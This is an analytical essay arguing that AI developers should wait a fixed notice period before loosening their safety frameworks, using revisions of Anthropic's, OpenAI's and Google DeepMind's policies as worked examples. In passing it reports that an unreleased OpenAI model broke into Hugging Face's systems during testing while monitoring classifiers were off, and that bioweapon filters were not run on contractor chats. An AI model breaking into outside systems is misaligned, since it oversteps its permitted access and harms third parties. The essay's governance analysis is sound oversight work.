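# Designing notice periods for loosening AI safety commitments: length, restarts and pending launches

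## What a notice period is and how AI safety frameworks are changed today

A notice period is the minimum time between when an organisation publishes the text of a change to its rules and when the change takes effect. Employment contracts, tenancies and many statutes have them. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections they will put in place as their models become more capable. The developers write these frameworks themselves and can usually change them with immediate effect. Loosening a framework means allowing something it forbade or dropping something it required. Under a notice rule, a developer that wanted to loosen its framework would have to publish the new version and keep following the old one for a fixed time before switching. No developer appears to have adopted such a rule.

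### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three started from conditional promises. Anthropic calls them "if-then" commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the third generation of its policy. If a model passes a certain level of capability, called the threshold, the company must bring in a stricter set of protections, called the safeguards.

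A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The safeguards for this threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also controls who is exempt from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and maintains security controls against theft of the model. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 under the label ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

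Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is hard. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

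A company in that position can treat the threshold as crossed and pay for the safeguards, or it can rewrite the threshold. Some rewrites will be sensible, because the people who drafted the thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that did not exist yet. But outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible rewrite from one made to avoid the safeguards, especially on the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic's change clause

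Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective 8 July 2026, sets out how the policy can be changed in section 4, item 8. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic commits to sharing the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and recording the differences in a changelog. It can therefore act on a new version as soon as it publishes it, so the minimum notice period is zero.

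Earlier wording was slightly stricter. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to note any update in the document before implementing it, and in the 2.x versions it promised to update the public text before a change took effect. Neither promise set a minimum period, so an hour's notice would have satisfied both. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list no edit to the clause, so "or on" was probably added in 3.0. That addition technically loosened the commitment, though it gave up only a small, unspecified amount of notice. Since the first version, the Board has had to approve changes and consult the Trust.

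Some of what an outsider would call Anthropic's rules are now outside its policy. Anthropic writes that the specifics of its ASL-3 protections may change, provided they stay at least as robust, and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Its safety goals are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which may also change. Item 8 covers only changes to the policy itself.

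### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

The largest loosening so far came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework. Until then, Anthropic had promised to put in place the safeguards needed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what competitors did, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 split that promise into a list of things Anthropic plans to do whatever anyone else does and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

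An appendix still contains a narrower commitment to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold the model back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and its own protections fall short of theirs.

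Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that ambiguous test results made a weak public case for joint action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For the last point it cited the research institute RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Alongside the loosening, Version 3.0 added new duties, including the Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

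It took effect on the day of its announcement. The page on which Anthropic (2026) keeps its past versions gives 24 February for both.

Anthropic's own account suggests that the change was not urgent, whatever the merits of its reasons. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, "has not yet arisen", and that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If so, waiting some weeks would have done little harm. But the old policy may have been close to constraining the company. Two weeks before the change, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced its finding that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automated AI research, and had added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult".

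That sequence does not show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid its requirements. A notice period would not have revealed the motive, but it would have made the motive matter less, because the old rule would still have applied to any model that reached the threshold during the wait.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks a few categories of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Proposals to change the framework follow the same process, and OpenAI commits to reviewing it at least once a year. The framework sets no waiting time for changes. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025, the same day as its announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

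OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, lists OpenAI's conditions for relaxing them: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgement is useful, but OpenAI could make it on the same day it relaxed the requirement.

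Google DeepMind's clause is even looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company said it would review the document periodically and expected it to evolve substantially. It set no waiting period between publishing a new version and applying it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. OpenAI said in its statement that it had first published the framework in December 2023, well before models came near such capabilities.

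Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the text dated from 2023, despite an update in 2025. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to an incident during testing, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI introduced alongside the announcement. Classifiers sample every token (a fragment of text that a model processes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add roughly 20% to the computing bill. The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage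 of training, on its most capable models.

All of that is tightening, and in the announcement itself, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote of strengthening its safeguards. It is unknown whether the rewritten framework will be tighter or looser. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level under the existing framework, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on the company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, include no new framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release, but no replacement text or effective date for one had come to light by then.

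OpenAI has given the public at least three months' warning that a change is coming, which is more than Anthropic gave for version 3.0. But OpenAI has not published the new wording, so readers cannot compare it with the old text or object to anything specific. They cannot tell whether the company plans to change the Critical threshold, or in which direction.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

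California's SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI, requires a large developer to publish its modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, must give the European Commission's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Both duties apply after the company has decided on the change, and under the Californian rule the new framework may have been in effect for a month before anyone outside the company reads it.

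These duties also may not fully cover the documents that people usually have in mind. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under both the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise meets SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. A company might therefore loosen its better-known policy, leave the legal framework unchanged, and owe the state no explanation. That would depend on how much of the policy it had carried over into the legal framework.

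### What a delay can do, and what it cannot

The simplest use of a notice period is to give people time to read a change before it takes effect. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers told the company that two passages were unclear. One was the threshold for automated AI research, which described compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast, or only that researchers had become twice as productive, which is a much lower bar. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, after the ambiguous threshold had been in force for 37 days. With a notice period of that length, readers could have raised the problem before the threshold took effect.

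Large changes take readers longer to review, but Anthropic gave readers more help with small ones. It posted redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for the modest revisions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its version page lists no redline for 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Readers who wanted to know what 3.0 had removed had to compare two long documents, and by then the older one no longer applied.

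Employees have a particular stake in a notice period because it would let them argue about a loosening while the old rule still applied. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Once a loosening takes effect, anonymous reporting no longer covers conduct that the new text allows, because that conduct is no longer a breach.

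A notice period can also stop a company from changing a rule just to launch a model that the rule would have delayed. Critics of Anthropic's version 2.2 raised this worry in May 2025. Suppose that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI had published a new framework with the Critical threshold set just above Astra's abilities. With no notice period, it could have released Astra under the lighter requirements that week. With a 60-day period, the old requirements would have applied until 17 October, and OpenAI would have had to build the safeguards or hold back a finished model for two months. In reality, OpenAI kept the old text and applied it to Astra. A notice period leaves the company free to change the rule but removes most of the reason to rush the change, provided that the period ends after the planned launch date.

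A notice period also gives the company time to reconsider. People who draft a rule with a launch approaching may think differently of it a month later, and during the notice period they can withdraw or amend the text before acting on it. The evidence for this benefit is thinner. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The first drafts clearly had faults. But the July revision concerned what to do if AI tools sped up research while overall progress stayed flat or slowed. That problem came up more than four months after version 3.0, so the company might well not have found it during a notice period of a few weeks.

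A notice period delays a change but gives no one the power to veto it. When the period ends, the company may adopt the text exactly as first published, even if its staff, outside researchers and governments object. It doesn't have to respond to their objections unless a separate rule requires it to. Even Anthropic's Trust has only a right to be consulted under the change clause, and a notice period would not alter that. Pressure on the company would have to come from directors who change their minds, employees who threaten to leave, customers, the press or legislators.

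### The notice that Anthropic gives its users

Anthropic already gives notice of changes to its usage policy, which tells customers what they may and may not do with Claude. On 8 October 2026 it announced a revised version that would take effect on 12 November, 35 days later. There is no minimum notice period for changes to the policy that governs Anthropic's own handling of catastrophic risk.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because customers need time to change what they do. A business may have built a product on a use that the new policy forbids, and penalising it overnight would be unfair. If notice is only meant to give people time to adapt, nobody needs it for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which binds Anthropic, and Anthropic knows what is in a new version before anyone else does.

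Yet other people do rely on the policy. Anthropic hoped from the start that rival companies would adopt similar frameworks and that governments would draw on them in writing laws, and it credits the policy with some success on both counts. Employees also decide where to work partly because of such promises. These people don't have to change their conduct by a deadline, which makes their claim to notice weaker than a customer's. But the public has a stronger claim in another respect, because people cannot opt out of the risks of a more dangerous model, while a customer who dislikes the new usage policy can switch to another company. The usage policy also shows that a fast-moving AI company can finish a text, publish it and leave it unchanged for five weeks, which answers one practical objection to notice periods.

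## Which changes must wait, and what starts the clock

The notice period must apply only to changes that loosen a commitment, because applying it to every edit would delay typo corrections and new safeguards. Under a simple test, a change must wait if the new text allows any action the old text forbade or drops any duty the old text imposed.

A change is a loosening if a reader can describe a single model that needed stronger safeguards under the old text and does not need them under the new one, even if nobody has built that model. The test does not depend on the company's motives or the size of the risk, because the company and its critics are most likely to disagree about those. It also does not determine whether the loosening was a good idea.

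### Versions 3.3 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy

Two small revisions from 2026 give the test something to work on. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's version 3.1 with the wording that replaced it. (Version 3.2, in between, only gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more powers.)

| Clause | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
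| Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (3.3) | Model can "significantly help threat actors" make weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed; damage "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19 | Loosens and tightens |
| Extra risk analysis of a newly released model (3.3) | Required if the model is significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report | Required if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed in public | Loosens |
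| Threshold for automated AI research (3.4) | AI progress at double the rate expected without AI's help | Double that rate, and double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help | Loosens |
| Staff who see full Risk Reports (3.4) | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees; regular-clearance staff get a lightly redacted copy | Loosens |
| Public models a Risk Report covers (3.4) | All those out on the day of publication | All those out on a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier | Loosens |
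| Redactions in the public report (3.4) | No duty to say where they are | Anthropic must disclose that each one exists | Tightens |
| Outside review (3.4) | One or more reviewers receive the report | Different reviewers may receive different parts | Unclear |

When a model crosses the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3-strength protections to a wider set of uses and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting the most worrying threats. Suppose a model saves a team of experts months of work on a new pathogen but cannot replace any of them. It plausibly gives them significant help, which would cross the old threshold, but it does not cross the new one. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Its footnotes describe a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but no top specialist, of whom there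 are perhaps a few hundred.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, disputed that reasoning in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026). He argued that a shortage of top specialists is only one barrier among many, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass. It is harder in that a model must replace experts rather than help them, but he overlooks that it also counts weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the old threshold counted only far worse ones. A model that could replace the scarce specialist only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

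To see how the extra risk analyses changed, suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases B, which is far more capable, and analyses it in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. It later releases C, which is slightly better than B. The old wording would require a separate analysis of C because C is far ahead of A, but the new wording would not, because B has already had one. Readers would lose little in practice, since Anthropic publishes a system card with every major model. The same revision also appears to have narrowed the trigger for models used only inside the company. In version 3.1 the trigger covered risks from any of the policy's thresholds, but by version 3.4 it covered misalignment and automated research and no longer covered chemical and biological risks.

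Under version 3.1, the research threshold was met if the rate of AI progress that Anthropic observed or expected was at least twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the rate to be at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, so the threshold is now twice the higher of the two rates. Suppose the fastest rate seen without such help was 15 points a year on some index of capability, and that progress without it would have slowed to 8 points while actual progress is 16. That meets the old threshold of 16 but not the new one of 30.

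Anthropic also changed the requirement that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, in version 3.1, to a requirement that this seem likely, in version 3.4. Both edits make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas the trend may simply continue when AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

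This loosening also affected clauses whose wording did not change. The policy uses the research threshold to define a "highly capable" model, and that definition determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and when its remaining commitments to delay development apply. Anyone applying the test to a definition therefore has to apply it to every clause that uses the definition.

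The other loosenings in version 3.4 are more modest. Anthropic says that some information in its Risk Reports is now too sensitive to share with all regular-clearance staff, especially as the company grows. That is a serious reason, because leaks are a security risk. But the policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. The new minimum of 200 readers doesn't rise as the workforce grows, and the policy doesn't say who chooses them.

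Under the new wording, Anthropic's next Risk Report did not have to cover a new model, Claude Opus 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic published the report on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July, between those two dates, so the old wording would have required the report to cover the model. Readers could still consult the system card. Anthropic explained that it wanted to hold the reports to a high standard without having to add very recent developments at short notice.

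The clause on outside review is hard to classify because the old text was vague. Version 3.1 referred to sharing the report with one or more reviewers. If that required at least one of them to see all of it, then dividing the report among several reviewers is a loosening, because no outside reviewer has to see the whole report anymore. If the old text already allowed the report to be divided, the clause changes nothing.

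### Packages that loosen and tighten

Companies tend to make several changes to their frameworks at once. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a post for the research organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause and added the Risk Reports. Anthropic presented the update as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and to increase transparency.

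It is better to apply the test to each clause of such a package separately. Otherwise, a company could argue that the package is tighter on balance, and the company itself would be comparing a lost promise to pause with a new report, with no common unit for doing so. Under separate tests, Anthropic could have started its Risk Reports on 24 February while the old promise stayed in force until the notice period ended.

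Some changes are harder to separate into loosening and tightening. The new weapons threshold, for example, is higher than the old one in one respect and lower in another. During the notice period, a developer can follow both texts and protect any model that crosses either threshold. If the two texts conflict, the old one should prevail until the period ends.

One objection to a notice rule is that a company may agree to new safeguards only if it can drop old ones on the same day. The company can still make that exchange, but it has to deliver the new safeguards first. If it holds them back so that both changes happen together, the public is no worse off during the wait than before, because the old commitments still apply.

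### Changes described as clarifications

In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the weapons threshold. Two days after that version took effect, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company called the same edit "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that the arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. They would also work if the company had raised the threshold, because a model that falls short of a lower threshold also falls short of a higher one. To show that an edit only clarifies a threshold, the company has to argue that any model that would have crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one.

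Mowshowitz thought the change should be called a "revision" rather than a "clarification". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion and connects it to the testing. Anthropic had run only automated biology tests on Opus 4.8, reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold. The post questions that shortcut, partly because the threshold had since changed and partly because Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests.

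Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. The company says it had cleared Mythos Preview because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Those weaknesses suggest that a model cannot replace a leading specialist, but they are less relevant to whether it can significantly help one. So Anthropic may well have already been reading the old threshold in the new sense. If so, the loosening happened earlier, when the company adopted that reading, and it only wrote the reading down in version 3.3.

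The company doesn't always label its changes consistently. On its website, it said that neither of the two main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it also described the revision as mostly clarification, but said that the new research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

A third example comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic had planned to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic "clarified the language", so that the 90 days now run from the deployment of a model trained on the updated text. If Anthropic revises the constitution in January and deploys the first model trained on it in June, it would have to publish by April under the old wording and by September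 under the new. This loosening is mild because the roadmap contains goals, not firm commitments. But if a notice rule covers only the main policy, a company can move a promise into another document and loosen it there. A notice rule therefore needs to name the documents it covers.

### Replacing a fixed test with a judgement

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests may miss new dangers or be overly conservative.

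Both halves of that explanation are reasonable. Judgement can lead the company to add safeguards when a fixed test misses a danger, but it also lets the company release a model that an overly cautious test would have held back. The second possibility is enough to make the change a loosening. A company that mainly wants to catch more dangers can avoid the wait by keeping the fixed test as a minimum and adding judgement on top.

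The same revision contained a clearer case. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a "checkpoint"; a model that reached it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of the safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3 protections.

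Judgement also makes later loosenings harder to see. The first version of the research threshold in 2026 compared AI progress with the record from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders can check. Version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution. Nobody can observe that rate, and Anthropic can change its estimate of it without editing the policy.

### New readings of an unchanged text

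A company can loosen a rule by interpreting it differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy does not require notice of any of them.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind. Its first policy had named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and the company had since used different tasks without changing the policy. Anthropic conceded that the text was ambiguous and "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment, and they may have, but outsiders could not compare the two sets before Anthropic used the new one.

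Even attentive readers struggle to tell whether a rule has changed or only its interpretation. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a LessWrong post, one participant examined a charge that Anthropic had quietly moved a threshold. The participant concluded that Anthropic "didn't clearly change policy", but had either used a bad early-warning test or come to think the tasks very easy, without mentioning this in its report. Someone who had repeated the charge in public then apologised and corrected it.

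A notice rule can cover such cases if it treats a new reading of a clause as a change to its text. The company would publish any reading that permits something its earlier reading forbade, then wait before relying on it. A reviewer can compare the new reading with how the company applied the clause in earlier system cards and Risk Reports. If the company has never applied the clause, the reviewer can ask what an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean when it was published.

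A notice rule will not catch a company that fails to follow its policy. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Version 2.0 had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the usual safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. If Anthropic had changed its mind and decided that contractors belonged to one of those groups, a notice rule would have required it to publish that decision. If it had overlooked them, it had no decision to publish, and its channel for reporting breaches is the better tool for such failures.

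### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

The company is the obvious first choice to decide whether a change loosens the policy, since it wrote both versions and knows which models each would affect. But it also has the most to gain from calling a loosening a clarification. At Anthropic, the same officer proposes changes, interprets the policy and approves decisions to deploy models, so letting that officer classify changes too would give one person all four roles.

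The Board already approves every change, and it could classify changes at the same meeting. Directors are less involved in the launch schedule than executives, but they depend on the executives for technical advice and are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in that success. Since version 3.2, it has also been able to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and request a review itself. Giving it a say in classification would be a small extension of that role.

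An outside reviewer would be the most independent, and Anthropic already has suitable criteria for choosing one. Reviewers of its Risk Reports need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. They get 30 days to comment on a whole report, but comparing two versions of a clause is a much smaller job and might take a few days. A company can choose friendly reviewers and keep hiring them, which is a reason to leave the choice to the Trust.

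These arrangements can be combined, with the company classifying each change first. If it calls the change a loosening, the notice period begins and nobody needs to review the label. If it calls the change neutral or a tightening, the change can take effect at once only if an outside reviewer approved by the Trust agrees in writing. If the reviewer disagrees or is unsure, the change must wait.

Waiting is the right default because a reviewer who mistakes a loosening for a clarification does much more harm than one who makes the opposite mistake. The first deprives the public of the whole notice period, while the second delays a text that changes nothing by a few weeks. A company that wants to adopt a stricter reading can follow it immediately, since it is always free to do more than its policy requires.

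Companies may ask for an exemption for minor changes, because "any action" is a demanding standard. It would have delayed parts of versions 3.3 and 3.4, though nothing in 3.2. But the amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether a change is minor. In May 2025 Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. The amendment removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic argued that those insiders made little difference to the risks in question. That may be right, but readers could have examined the argument during a notice period. An exemption for spelling, formatting and broken links would be safe, and companies can collect small loosenings and publish them together.

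### Why administrative law delays the opposite changes

In American administrative law, by contrast, an agency normally has to wait before imposing a restriction but can lift one at once. The Administrative Procedure Act, at 5 U.S.C. 553(d), requires a federal agency to publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but exempts a rule that "grants or recognizes an exemption or relieves a restriction".

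That makes sense because the delay exists for the people who must obey the rule. A factory facing a new emissions limit needs time to buy filters and train staff. If the agency abolishes the limit, the factory has nothing to prepare for, and waiting 30 days would only prolong a burden the agency has decided to remove.

The factory's neighbours benefit as soon as a new limit takes effect and may suffer as soon as it is lifted. If the delay were meant to protect them, it would apply when the agency lifted a limit, not when it imposed one.

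An AI company is in the factory's position, and people outside it are in the neighbours'. Unlike the factory, the company sets its own rules, so it can choose a later effective date if it needs time to build a new safeguard. Copying section 553(d) into a safety framework would delay every new safeguard by a month and let every loosening take effect immediately.

The Act also gives the neighbours two other protections. An agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it adopts a rule, and people harmed by the rule can often challenge it in court. These protections apply to many rules that relieve a restriction, even though the 30-day delay does not. A voluntary framework offers neither protection, so the notice period may be outsiders' only chance to object before the change takes effect.

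Section 553(d) also exempts interpretative rules, in which an agency explains how it reads an existing law. A notice rule for AI frameworks should not copy that exemption either, because it would let a company loosen its policy without waiting, by announcing a new interpretation of it.

### What a valid notice contains

The notice should include the full new text and a copy with every change marked. Both should cover any other document the change affects. In version 3.4, for example, a reader needs to see the new research threshold next to the commitments that depend on it. If a rewrite is so extensive that marked changes would be unreadable, the company can instead list each old commitment and say where it now appears or that it was dropped.

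The notice should also give the reasons for each loosening and the evidence behind them. The changelog for version 3.3 covered the weapons threshold in one clause. A fuller notice would have explained why Anthropic regards scarce specialists as the main barrier to new weapons, and what its tests and outside experts had shown about the other barriers. A virologist who disagreed could then have answered Anthropic's argument. Some of that evidence might help an attacker, so the company could give that part only to the outside reviewer and say publicly that it had done so.

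Anyone who suspects that the company is changing the rule to suit a launch will most want to know which models are affected. The notice should list the models, including pending ones, to which the old and new texts apply differently. Mowshowitz made a similar request when he hoped that Anthropic would say explicitly if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old weapons threshold but not the new one, though he believed it had not. A company that is reluctant to reveal unreleased models can use code names. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report used the name "Model 2" for an internal model that the company had no plans to release.

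The new wording also matters for later models, because it affects what the company looks for. Anthropic applied the revised weapons threshold to Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) describes the tests as checks on whether the model could replace extremely specialised expertise, and Anthropic concluded that it could not. During a notice period, a company would also have to report its conclusion under the old wording.

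The clock should start on the first day when all of these items are public and the company has told people that the notice exists. Anthropic listed version 3.3 on its policy page, with a marked copy, on the day it took effect, but Mowshowitz wrote that he learned of the change only from the 244-page system card he had just read. An email to subscribers and a post on the company's news page would be easy ways to reach such readers.

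An announcement without the text should not start the clock. OpenAI's announcement of a rewrite in August 2026 gave readers no clause to apply the test to. Similarly, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency announce a proposal with only a description of the subjects and issues involved, but the 30-day wait under section 553(d) starts when the rule itself is published.

The notice period should start when the company publishes the text of the revision. If announcing a revision were enough, a company could spend the notice period writing it and publish the text on the day it took effect. It could also treat one general statement as notice of every later change. Anthropic already describes its policy as "a living document" that it will continually update, and Google DeepMind has said that it expects its framework to evolve substantially. Either company could then cite its statement as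 notice of any future revision.

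## How long the notice should run compared with the pace of model releases

Suppose a company has a notice period of N days and publishes a loosened commitment L days before launching a model that depends on the change. If N is greater than L, the old commitment still applies on launch day, so the company must either meet it or delay the launch by N − L days. Otherwise, the new commitment is already in effect and the launch goes ahead as planned.

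For example, a company publishes a loosened commitment on 1 March and plans a launch for 21 March, so L is 20. A 14-day notice period ends on 15 March and doesn't affect the launch. A 30-day period ends on 31 March, ten days after the planned launch.

But the company decides when to publish. If it knows the 30-day rule applies, it can publish on 19 February and still launch on 21 March. Each extra day of notice then moves publication a day earlier without delaying the launch. For a company that plans ahead, a longer notice period mainly means earlier disclosure, which is still useful because outsiders can read the change when the company can more easily alter its plans for the model.

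### How early a company can see the need

A notice period delays a launch only if the company decides late that it wants to loosen a commitment. Suppose the company in the example learns on 9 March, 12 days before launch, that its model will cross a threshold it now considers badly drawn. Under a 30-day rule, a new threshold can't take effect until 8 April. The launch slips by 18 days unless the company meets the old requirement.

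Companies can foresee some loosenings months ahead. The problems Anthropic cited in defence of version 3.0, such as competition between developers, had developed over time. Companies also finish some texts well before publishing them. Anthropic gave its staff a revised procedure for reporting breaches of the policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, at least 24 days later.

Capability findings are harder to foresee. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned share sale. On 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". A week later, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. Eight days later, on 10 November, it reported that it had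 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic did not rewrite the threshold in those eight days. If it had published a higher one on 2 November, any notice period longer than eight days would have kept the existing threshold in force when the company reached its finding. Here L ended at a finding about the company's overall rate of progress. A company can cross such a threshold without launching anything, so a notice rule should not refer only to launches.

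Zinner also reports an earlier near miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report and calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic had raised the threshold a week earlier, on 8 July. Even a 14-day notice period would have required Anthropic to judge the July figures against the earlier, lower threshold as well.

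If the notice period is much longer than companies can plan ahead, they have a reason to publish loosenings they may never need. A company facing a 180-day wait might propose a higher threshold for every model in its plans. Readers would then have to work out which proposals the company meant to use, and an unneeded loosening might take effect because nobody had bothered to object.

### Revisions and the launches that followed them

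Past revisions show how large L has been when companies did not have to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that dates every revision of the policy. The table pairs each revision that loosened something, or may have, with the next launch to which the changed text could apply. The last column gives the shortest of four notice periods (14, 30, 60 and 90 days) that would have kept the old text in force at that launch.

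| Revision | Published | Next launch | Gap in days (L) | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | 7 | 14 |
| Google DeepMind's second framework | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February | 1 | 14 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 52 | 60 |
| OpenAI version 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April | 1 | 14 |
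| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 | 14 |
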